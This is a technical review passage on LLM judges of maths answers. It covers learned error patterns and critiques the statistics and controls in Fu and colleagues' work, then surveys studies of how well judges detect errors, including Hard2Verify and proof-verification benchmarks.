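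A topic pattern affects the first row of the table. It gives the judge a reason to start with higher odds of an error, which can properly change the verdict. Suppose something unusual in the working doubles the odds of an error. At a base rate of 23%, the chance of an error rises to 37%, so the judge should say "correct". At a base rate of 55%, it rises to 71%, so the judge should say "wrong". But the pattern comes without a base rate, so the judge has to guess how far to adjust.

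The extreme case is a judge that flags every answer on the topic. On the 20 modular arithmetic problems, its detection rate and false alarm rate would both be 100%. Its verdicts would therefore multiply the odds by one, adding no information beyond the problem's topic.

A pattern that names a kind of slip, such as the carried-over remainder, can do more. If it raised the judge's detection rate from 68% to 80% and left false alarms at 10%, the chance that an answer judged "correct" is actually wrong would fall from about 10% to 6% at the 23% base rate. Such a pattern can also mislead the judge. The right remainder for 7¹⁰² is 24, the same as for 7², so a judge looking for a carried-over remainder might reject a correct answer.

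### Three routes to a verdict

A judge with an error pattern can reach its verdict in at least three ways. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, check the steps in the reply, or call the answer wrong just because the problem's topic matches the pattern. The table uses the modular arithmetic pattern to show what each method would lead to if the judge carried it out perfectly.

| Reply | Solves afresh | Checks the steps | Applies the pattern |
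|---|---|---|---|
| 24 for 7¹⁰⁰, remainder carried over from 7² | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 for 7¹⁰⁰, sound working | correct | correct | wrong |
| 1 for 7¹⁰⁰, from the false claim that every even power of 7 leaves 1 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| A wrong answer to a geometry problem, with an error in the working | wrong | wrong | correct |

All three routes produce the same verdict on the first reply, so the verdict alone cannot show which one the judge took. Comparing its verdicts on right and wrong replies to the same problem is more informative, because a judge that applies the pattern mechanically gives both the same verdict. The judge's written reasoning may also help, but Fu and colleagues ask it to reason about the pattern, so a judge that had worked out the remainder might still cite the topic as its reason.

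Models can also fail to follow a pattern, as Mixtral did with the shoe-colour rule. Zhou, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may therefore not reflect how good a pattern is.

The third row of the table describes a common situation on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to olympiad-style problems. Of 146 problems with a definite final answer, the models got 117 right, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those. In one case, the model tested a few small values of n, found no further solutions and concluded that there were none. A perfect step checker would reject the other 59 right answers, and these would count as false alarms if the reference labels were based on final answers. The gap between right answers and sound reasoning is probably smaller on MATH, where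 the problems are easier, but the judge and the reference labels still need to use the same definition of "correct".

### Does guidance help judges?

Guo and colleagues also tested whether judges find more flawed solutions when given a list of errors to look for. Their full set has 204 problems, including proofs, with one solution each. With the plain prompt, the judge verifies the whole solution and says whether it is correct. With the error list, it must also check for guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mistakes with inequalities and logical fallacies. A third prompt has the judge assess one step at a time, and a fourth combines this with the error list. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, with flawed solutions as the positive class.

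| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Error list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The error list helped every judge, by about 10 points on average. Checking step by step without the list added about 5 points on average but made Gemini-2.0-flash slightly worse. One risk of this method is that the judge rejects the whole solution if it rejects a single step. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, it would reject about 23% of sound five-step solutions. Solutions in this set average five steps.

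F1 can reward a judge for marking more solutions wrong. On the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the published scores fit a set in which every solution is flawed, so a judge that rejected everything would get 100%. The number of false alarms the error list caused would be more useful. Guo and colleagues do not give this figure, but it can be worked out for the 56 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection of problems and solutions for training models. Of these solutions, 26 are flawed and 30 are sound. F1 is twice the number of detected errors, divided by the sum of the number of flagged solutions and the number of flawed ones. These counts are whole numbers, and for each judge and prompt only one combination fits both the score on this subset and the overall score.

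| Judge | Flawed solutions detected (of 26), plain → error list | False alarms (of 30), plain → error list |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7 → 12 | 4 → 10 |
| o1-mini | 9 → 15 | 8 → 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 → 16 | 6 → 7 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 16 → 22 | 9 → 12 |

With the list, the detection rate across the four judges rose from 38% to 63%, while the false alarm rate rose from about 23% to 29%. The list therefore made the judges more likely to call a solution wrong, but it also made them better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Their "wrong" verdicts became only slightly more reliable, rising from 60% to 65% correct. These are small numbers, and o1-mini, unlike the overall trend, raised fewer false alarms with the list.

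This is encouraging for patterns that name a kind of slip, but the list is fixed and was not learned from the answering model's past failures. It also closely matches the categories that the graduate students used to label the errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the judge what counts as an error, for instance that a right answer reached by guessing should fail. Such guidance would not help a judge that only checks whether the final answer is right.

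The closest test of learned guidance is about writing quality. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) extended HypoGeniC to learn scoring criteria from 30 human ratings of summaries or stories, along with published research on evaluation. Each criterion describes one aspect of the text and what deserves a high or low score. The judge rates the text from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, and the final score is the average. On average, these scores correlated with human ratings 11.86% more strongly than scores from G-Eval, a method that uses no human ratings.

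Two further tests show where the gain came from. When a model wrote the criteria from its general knowledge instead of from the ratings and research, performance fell by 7.25%. When Li and colleagues merged the five learned criteria into one and asked for a single score, it fell by 8.19%. The second result is a reason to apply patterns one at a time and combine the verdicts, as HypoGeniC's weighted vote does, instead of putting them all in one prompt. The criteria also worked about as well on a different dataset for the same task. But standards for a good story are partly a matter of taste, which a judge can learn from people's ratings. The correct answer to a maths problem, such as the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 25, doesn't depend on who is marking, so the gain may not carry over to maths.

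*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that more elaborate guidance often made judges worse. It compared five ways of instructing a judge to score school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest was a single prompt with the experts' scoring rubric. In the other four, a model rewrote the rubric, the judge scored a list of items one by one, a model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or a program searched for the wording that gave the smallest error on synthetic examples.

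The single rubric did best overall. Its scores were 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' than the baseline judges' were, but this gap does not show that having a rubric helps, because the baselines were other models using the same rubric. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than leaving it whole. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, possibly because they chose their criteria by how well they matched real human ratings, whereas Dev and colleagues tuned the weights of theirs on 85 synthetic examples. Rewriting the rubric and searching for better wording often added noise or overfitted to the synthetic data. HypoGeniC learns from real answers, but its patterns could also overfit, because it keeps those that score best on a limited set of examples.

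## What the reported pattern accuracies show

Fu and colleagues list 75 patterns, fifteen for each of their five concept lists, with accuracies from 0.593 to 0.834. In these runs, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the patterns and applied them. Whether an accuracy of 0.83 is good evidence that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones depends on how many of the answers were wrong and how well the judge would have done without a pattern. Fu and colleagues report neither. They used the scores to choose which patterns to write new problems from.

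### Ten patterns and 200 new problems

Fu and colleagues picked two high-scoring patterns from each list and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write problems on those topics. They told the model that "students" were very likely to fail on each pattern and asked it for challenging problems similar to those in MATH. After filtering out flawed problems and proof questions, they drew 20 problems at random for each pattern and had the same model try to solve them.

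| Concept list | The model fails on | Pattern accuracy | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | calculation and conversion | 0.818 | 90% |
| Baseline | coordinate geometry with graph interpretation | 0.816 | 95% |
| Coarsest | geometry with algebra | 0.834 | 70% |
| Coarsest | prealgebra with algebra | 0.830 | 90% |
| Low granularity | modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties | 0.823 | 45% |
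| Low granularity | spatial reasoning, geometric theorems | 0.823 or 0.809 | 60% |
| Middle | function evaluation and composition | 0.823 | 90% |
| Middle | linear equations and systems | 0.820 | 95% |
| Finest | function evaluation and basic transformations | 0.794 | 55% |
| Finest | integer arithmetic | 0.788 | 95% |

The spatial reasoning pattern has two accuracies because it appears twice in its list.

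Fu and colleagues conclude that pattern accuracy predicts how hard the new problems are, because the more accurate pattern in each list led to the lower solve rate. They also think that broad categories are not specific enough, that very fine ones limit the creativity of the model writing the problems, and that redundant ones, like those in the baseline list, make both patterns and problems worse. They acknowledge that with 20 problems per pattern, one error changes the solve rate by five percentage points.

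The results only partly support this account of how detail affects solve rates. From the low-granularity list to the finest one, the solve rate for the better pattern rises from 45% to 90% and then falls to 55%, although Fu and colleagues describe solve rates as rising. The baseline list's two solve rates are the same as the middle list's, but they describe the baseline problems as the easiest.

The lists don't differ clearly in pattern accuracy either. The median accuracies, calculated from the published scores, are 0.781 for the baseline list, 0.779 for the coarsest, 0.790 for low granularity and 0.750 for the middle list. The baseline list's redundancy does not seem to have lowered its patterns' accuracy much. The low-granularity list's lead over the coarsest amounts to one or two answers in 150.

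### Do more accurate patterns give harder problems?

Fu and colleagues report no significance tests, but some are easy to calculate from their figures. All five pairs come out in the predicted order, which would happen once in 32 times if accuracy were unrelated to difficulty (a one-sided p-value of about 0.03). However, two of the pairs differ by just one problem out of 20.

The relationship disappears across all ten patterns, where the correlation between accuracy and solve rate is about −0.05, or +0.05 using the spatial reasoning pattern's lower score. The claim predicts a clearly negative correlation. However, all ten patterns scored between 0.79 and 0.83, and even a real relationship would be hard to see over such a narrow range. Writing problems from weak patterns as well, such as the one about multi-step linear equations, which scored 0.593, would be more informative. Problems could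 also be written from the most accurate pattern in the low-granularity list, which combines multi-step reasoning with sequences and function analysis. It scored 0.826, higher than both patterns Fu and colleagues used from that list, even though they say they selected the top two.

The bigger problem is that the accuracies within each pair are almost equal. The finest list has the largest gap in solve rates, 55% against 95%, but its accuracies are 0.79375 and 0.7875. If the judge tried each pattern on 160 answers, the two differ by one verdict, 127 correct against 126. That is a weak basis for predicting that the two sets of problems differ in difficulty, though they probably do.

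The duplicates in the lists suggest how noisy the scores are. The pattern about "multi-step reasoning, deduction, diagram use" appears once with a capital M and once without, and scores 0.785 and 0.816. The three versions of the claim about prealgebra and algebra score 0.636, 0.807 and 0.830, which covers most of the range of all 75 patterns. Some of this variation could come from the judge's sensitivity to wording, and some from HypoGeniC testing each version on different answers.

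By comparison, the accuracies within each of the five pairs differ by at most 0.6 points, or 1.3 points for the low-granularity pair if the spatial reasoning pattern's lower score is used. With gaps this small and noise this large, the truly better pattern would score higher only slightly more than half the time. It would therefore be almost as unlikely for all five pairs to come out in the correct order if Fu and colleagues are right as if accuracy and difficulty are unrelated.

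### How hard the new problems are

Fu and colleagues compare their solve rates with the model's 77% score on MATH. That score is Meta's result, which NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page reproduces, and it does not come from a run with Fu and colleagues' settings. They could have calculated their own figure, because they had the model attempt every MATH problem five times.

If the model's solve rate on MATH is about 77%, the new problems were no harder than MATH on average. The model solved 157 of the 200, or 78.5%, and did better than 77% on six of the ten sets. The modular arithmetic set stands out, since a model with a 77% solve rate would solve nine or fewer of 20 problems only about 0.2% of the time. It would solve 11 or fewer (55%) about 2.5% of the time and 12 or fewer (60%) about 7% of the time. The sets with those solve rates are therefore weaker evidence that the model finds some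 types of problem harder, especially since a low score is more likely to occur by chance among ten sets.

A simpler way to find problems that this model fails is to take them from an existing benchmark. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.3 70B* page lists a score of 42% on Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level, which is slightly below the model's solve rate on the modular arithmetic set. However, the pipeline's purpose is to produce new problems. The same page lists a best score of 98% on Level 5, so the patterns describe the weaknesses of a model from December 2024 that the best models have since far surpassed.

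Fu and colleagues print one set of 20 problems for each list, and some of these problems suggest other reasons for the solve rates:

- **Modular arithmetic (45%).** One problem asks how many six-digit numbers have a digit sum divisible by 7, and another how many four-digit multiples of 16 do not contain the digit 5. Both need a long count, so the model could fail them without any weakness in modular arithmetic. A third asks for x such that 9x leaves the same remainder as 30 when divided by 99. No such x exists, because 9x and 99 are both multiples of 9 and 30 is not.
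- **Function evaluation and basic transformations (55%).** At least five of the formulas seem to be missing brackets. In "abs(f-19)/f+7", for example, it is unclear whether the 7 belongs in the denominator. A model may get these wrong just by reading the formula differently from the answer key.
- **Geometry with algebra (70%).** One problem refers to "Problem 7" and another to a diagram that isn't there.
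- **Function evaluation and composition (90%).** None of the 20 problems involves composing functions. They are mostly word problems and linear equations, which fit the other pattern from the same list.

Flawed problems could produce the effect that Fu and colleagues report. They observed that Llama wrote more flawed problems when the pattern was more accurate. If their filter missed a similar share of flawed problems each time, the sets from the most accurate patterns would contain the most flawed problems, and that alone would lower their solve rates.

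The last set in the list may be mislabelled, and if so, the solve rates might be mixed up too. The two sets from the middle list differ by only one problem. Swapping their solve rates would leave four of the five pairs in the predicted order and give a p-value of about 0.19.

Fu and colleagues also noticed that larger or more capable models wrote much harder problems from the same kind of prompt, which is one reason they used only Llama. They do not report solve rates for problems written without a pattern, or from a pattern on an arbitrary topic, so it is unclear how much harder the patterns made the problems than the instruction to be challenging would have done alone.

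Existing problems would give a more direct test and avoid the flaws in the generated ones. *EvalTree* (2025), which also describes model weaknesses in words, sets the standard that a model should do badly on problems that test each weakness attributed to it. Fu and colleagues could use their five attempts at each MATH problem to compare the solve rate on modular arithmetic with the rates on other topics.

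### The accuracies as a test of the judge

Even a perfect relationship between accuracy and difficulty would show only that the patterns identify hard topics. The judge does not help solve the new problems, so only the accuracies themselves can provide evidence about the judge.

The modular arithmetic pattern's accuracy is 0.8227, which fits 116 correct verdicts out of 141. If HypoGeniC received only consistently failed problems, then all 141 answers were wrong. In that case, the accuracy is the share of wrong answers detected, with 25 missed, and it doesn't measure how often the pattern would reject correct answers. A program that always printed "wrong" would score 100%, higher than any of the 75 patterns.

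If the set also included correct answers, as the label slot in the prompt suggests, the meaning of the score depends on what share of the answers were correct. The next table shows this for an accuracy of 82.3%, and its last column gives the range of balanced accuracies consistent with that score.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Always "wrong" | Always "correct" | Balanced accuracy of the judge |
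|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 56% to 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 23% | 23% | 77% | 61% to 88% |

The result would be impressive if half the answers were wrong, but if 80% were wrong, the judge could be anything from very good to little better than random guessing.

If all the answers were wrong, the scores also suggest that the judge was not simply rejecting every answer whose topic matched the pattern and accepting the rest. A judge that did this would get a score equal to the pattern's coverage, which is its share of all the errors. In the low-granularity list, the best scores for patterns about modular arithmetic, spatial reasoning, combinatorics and sequences are 0.82, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.78. These add up to 3.2, so if the judge had only matched topics, the average failed problem would belong to more than three of the four, which seems very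 unlikely for MATH. The judge must have rejected many answers on other topics, either because it found mistakes in them or because the warning made it more suspicious in general.

A set of only wrong answers would also favour vague patterns, because without correct answers there is no penalty for being too broad. Stringham and colleagues point out that a description such as "complex problem solving" may cover many errors but also many correct answers, so they measure the error ratio alongside coverage. A bias towards vague patterns may explain why the top pattern in the low-granularity list is about multi-step reasoning.

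### Scores from the training loop

The published accuracies probably don't come from held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in writing or choosing the patterns, although Fu and colleagues describe HypoGeniC as scoring patterns on such examples. The decimals suggest that the judge tried different patterns on different numbers of answers. The highest score in the coarsest list fits 131 correct verdicts out of 157, the highest in the low-granularity list fits 138 out of 167, and another in the middle list fits 159 out of 194. On a held-out test set, the judge would normally try every pattern on the same number of answers. HypoGeniC's training loop produces unequal totals because it tries only the patterns with the highest rewards on each example. The totals would fit a training set of about 200 answers, the size that Zhou, Liu and colleagues used in their experiments.

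Scores from training are usually too high, because HypoGeniC keeps the patterns that happened to do well. Suppose fifteen patterns all had a true accuracy of 0.78 and the judge tried each one on a different set of 150 answers. The best would score about 0.84 on average by luck, slightly above the highest accuracy that Fu and colleagues report. In practice, the patterns are tested on many of the same answers, which reduces this effect, but HypoGeniC also chooses from more than fifteen candidates, which increases it.

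The scores would be imprecise even without this bias. Treating the 141 answers as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.89 for the modular arithmetic pattern's score. Twelve of the fifteen low-granularity patterns have scores in that range.

A held-out test would have taken little extra work. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran such tests in their own experiments. In their instructions for the HypoGeniC package, they ask for separate training, validation and test files and include a place for a few-shot baseline prompt.

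### Controls that would isolate a pattern's effect

The most basic control is to run the same judge on the same answers without a pattern. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in their hypothesis-generation benchmark, on tasks such as detecting fake reviews and predicting which papers get cited. The table gives average percentage accuracy on test data from a different source than the training data.

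| Model | No pattern | Few-shot | Patterns written without data | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 60.1 | 68.9 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.9 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 62.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.0 |

Scores were 5 to 18 points higher with HypoGeniC than without a pattern, while patterns that a model wrote without seeing any data added almost nothing on average. This is fairly good evidence that the learned content mattered on these tasks. But for Llama, HypoGeniC did no better than a few examples in the prompt, and patterns written without data made the judge worse. The benefit may be smaller in maths, where a judge can often work out the answer itself.

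For maths, scoring the judge models without patterns would also help explain the differences between them. To count high-accuracy patterns, Fu and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.80 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 for Qwen3-14B. The models' accuracies may differ by about this much even without patterns.

Comparing accuracy with and without a pattern is not enough, because almost any addition to a prompt might make a judge stricter or more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found such an effect in judges of step-by-step maths solutions. Before giving its verdict, the judge saw a completed exchange in which it had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. Control runs instead included an unrelated exchange of the same length. The checking exchange lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8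 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran the judges on wrong solutions, and found that the judges had mostly become less willing to report errors. They detected no improvement in telling correct solutions from wrong ones, although their test for this was only half as sensitive as their test for a change in strictness. An error pattern probably makes a judge more willing to report errors, since it warns of failure. If Fu and colleagues' answers were all wrong, any such increase in strictness would raise pattern accuracy, even if the same judge would reject many correct answers elsewhere.

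A shuffled pattern controls for this. The judge gets the same prompt with a pattern about a randomly chosen topic, so it still sees a warning, but one that fits the problem only by chance. A reversed pattern, such as "the model is unlikely to fail on modular arithmetic", would be an even stronger test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using answers to health questions. They reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged, so the verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one answering model and 32.2% for another.

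When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict flipped as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Some of the pairs may have been faulty, because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote both the reversed criteria and the paired answers. A stronger judge would also probably do better. Still, a judge can give verdicts that depend little on the criterion in its prompt, and an accuracy score for a single pattern would not reveal this.

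The following made-up results show how the controls work together. The judge sees 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones under each condition.

| Condition | Detected errors (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 60 | 10 | 75% |
| Shuffled pattern | 72 | 22 | 75% |
| Learned pattern | 80 | 22 | 79% |
| Always "wrong" | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the full table, only eight of the learned pattern's 20 extra detections depend on its content about the topic. The other 12 also occur with a shuffled pattern and come with 12 extra false alarms. On the wrong answers alone, the pattern seems to add 20 points, but always printing "wrong" scores highest.

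The answers for such a test should come from problems that HypoGeniC did not use to write or choose the patterns. They should also include both right and wrong answers to problems on the same topic. Otherwise, a pattern about a topic such as modular arithmetic could score well just because the answering model fails more often on that topic, even if the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

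## How well judges flag wrong answers without a reference

How much an error pattern can help depends on how well the judge does without one. Zhou and colleagues, whose detection rates for Qwen2.5-72B appeared earlier, provide the most detailed measurements, but their September 2025 study mostly covers models that were mid-sized even then. Later studies cover stronger judges, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026.

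### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both answering model and judge. One of the open models was Llama-3.3-70B, the answering model in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The models answered 2,347 maths problems 64 times each. The problems came from eight benchmarks and ranged from school word problems to olympiad questions. A rule-based program compared the final answers with the answer key, and other programs and two language models rechecked the answers it rejected.

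Each judge then read eight answers per problem from every answering model, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both. Without this balancing, the judges would have seen very few wrong answers from the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the share of all 15 models' attempts that solved it.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Judges accepted correct answers less often as the problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues think acceptance fell because a judge without a reference answer tends to solve the problem itself and reject any answer that differs from its own. The judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a harder problem.

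One of their examples is a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. When Bob picks, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags match only if he moves one of those two. The probability is therefore 1/3, which was Qwen2.5-3B's answer. GPT-4o, as judge, first counted two suitable balls out of six, but then counted only one, gave the probability as 1/5 and marked the answer wrong. One ball out of six would give 1/6, so 1/5 didn't follow from the judge's own reasoning either.

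Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level and had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts for mistakes in solving the problem. On hard problems, 39.1% of the explanations in which GPT-4o flagged a correct answer as wrong contained such a mistake.

The remaining 60% or so of the false alarms are still unexplained. In some, the judge may have reasonably objected to faulty working, since the reference labels depend only on the final answer. Guo and colleagues found faulty working behind about half of the right answers to their olympiad-style problems, so such objections probably explain part of the trend as well.

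### Why strong models' errors get through

How often a judge detects a wrong answer depends mainly on which model wrote it. Nearly every judge did worse as the answering models got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the steeper drops, detecting 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the trend, because Zhou and colleagues compared the answering models only on problems that each of them got wrong at least once.

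They attribute this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never state a final answer, and a judge can notice all of these without solving the problem. When GPT-4.1-mini checked a large sample of wrong answers for such surface errors, it found fewer of them in the answers of stronger models. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

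Qwen2.5-72B judged two wrong answers to the same problem, rejecting one and accepting the other. In the problem, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 cases out of 36) or both pick 2 (one case), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the ones with an odd sum and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both players pick 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this mistake in its explanation and accepted the answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

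Wrong reference answers could also cause some of the fall. If the reference answer is wrong, a strong model's correct answer is labelled "wrong", and a judge that accepts it is counted as missing an error. A weak model's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong. But faulty reference answers could explain a fall of 51 points only if they affected around half of the problems in the comparison, which is not plausible for these benchmarks.

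Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before reading the answer critically. Detection still fell as the answering models got stronger. It also fell, though less steeply, for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other judges, these two detected more errors on easier problems.

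### When a better judge helps

Overall, models that solve more problems are also better judges. The relationship is close to linear on problems of medium difficulty and much weaker on very easy or very hard ones. The table gives approximate figures for some of the judges that Zhou and colleagues discuss.

| Attempts by all models that solve the problem | Judge | Judge's own solve rate | Balanced accuracy |
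|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% |
| 40–50% | a weaker model | 50% | 70% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% |

On hard problems, a judge that solved 20 percentage points more of them was no better at judging. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge needs some minimum level of skill before extra ability helps. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differ by about ten points, perhaps because one is better at noticing subtle errors. Even at medium difficulty, where solving ability helps most, a judge that solved 30 points more of the problems had a balanced accuracy only about five points higher.

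### Patterns learned from a weaker model

These results count against learning error patterns from one model and using them to judge a newer one. A weak model's failures contain many surface errors, so patterns learned from them will mostly point the judge to mistakes it would have caught anyway. A pattern such as "overlooks special cases, like the one even prime" would be more useful, because it describes the kind of error Qwen2.5-72B missed. To find patterns like this, HypoGeniC would need wrong answers from a strong model, and these are slow to collect. A model that gets 23% of problems wrong produces 200 wrong answers in about 870 attempts, while one that gets 1% wrong needs about 20,000.

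Patterns about topics also go out of date when the answering model improves. In the earlier example, the answering model failed on 55% of modular arithmetic problems, so a judge with a 68% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate was right 89% of the time when it said "wrong". If a newer model failed on only 5% of these problems, the same judge's "wrong" verdicts would be right 26% of the time. If the newer model's errors were also harder to spot, and the detection rate dropped to 17%, that figure would fall to 8%. A pattern that still lists modular arithmetic as a likely failure would encourage the judge to make more of these mostly mistaken rejections.

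Topic patterns also make the judge more suspicious of answers to the problems where it is least reliable. If a topic is hard for models in general, the judge will often get its own answer wrong and reject correct ones, and the pattern gives it another reason to reject them.

### Solutions by frontier models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested judges on much harder problems. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems require a proof or other open-ended answer. A team of 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours checking the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier error. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least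 one wrong step.

Pandit and colleagues gave each judge the problem and the solution without a reference, and the judge marked every step. They counted a solution as rejected if the judge rejected any of its steps. The table gives rates in per cent for seven of the 29 judges.

| Judge | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps accepted | Wrong solutions detected | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
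| GPT-5 | 79 | 94 | 94 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 88 | 91 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 98 | 59 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 97 | 32 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 98 | 20 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 98 | 16 | 98 |

The weaker judges fail by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 173 of the 200 solutions, and 132 of those (76%) were wrong, barely below the 79% in the whole set. The best judges of autumn 2025 were already useful on olympiad problems, though about one in five of the solutions GPT-5 accepted were wrong (10 of 46).

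Fu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, as the judge for the pattern accuracies they list. MATH problems are far easier than these, so the 14% doesn't carry over, but it is a reason to want GPT-4.1-mini's detection rate without a pattern.

Pandit and colleagues also tested two ways of using more computing power for judging. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high lifted the harmonic mean of its two step-level rates from 61% to 75%. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting would have removed many of the smaller model's misses if they were random, so it seems to miss the same errors each time. Their examples fit this, including one where a judge accepted a step that proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs, without mentioning the gap.

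*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs graded by experts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but the share of flawed proofs they missed was 13 percentage points higher. Stronger judges have been released since, so the top figure is probably out of date.

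The prompt made a bigger difference than the model. A prompt that required strict checking of each step cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, because the judge started rejecting correct proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that judges were too lenient when given a basic grading prompt and no reference or marking scheme. On a scale from 0 to 7, GPT-5 marked proofs about one point too high on average, and GPT-4o 2.6 points too high.

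Naik and colleagues also read the flawed proofs that small judges accepted, and found that the judges commonly erred in two ways. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty argument and agrees with it, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. Other times it fills in a missing argument itself and then treats the proof as complete. They had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that counter these errors. One of the resulting prompts tells the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

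GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of 12 such prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. Counting success with any prompt is generous, because a judge that rejected a proof whenever one prompt led it to report an error would also reject sound proofs after a single false alarm. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of prompts with a voting rule, which accepts a proof if at least eight of 12 verdicts are "correct". On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

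This is the most encouraging result so far for learning guidance from failures. But Naik and colleagues learned from the judge's failures, whereas Fu and colleagues learned from the answering model's. Guidance learned from the judge's failures may last longer, since it stays relevant when a new answering model replaces the old one. It also carried over to other judges, as the search used only GPT-OSS-120B but the vote improved all four open models.

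### Errors that survive a reference solution

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether six models from 2024 could name the first wrong step in an incorrect solution, with or without a full reference solution. The test used 1,002 incorrect solutions to school word problems, averaging about six steps, and 2,077 to MATH problems, averaging about 13. The table gives the percentage of first errors the models located.

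| Model | School problems, no reference | School problems, with reference | MATH, no reference | MATH, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18 | – | 10 | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50 | 62 | 24 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 39 | 44 |
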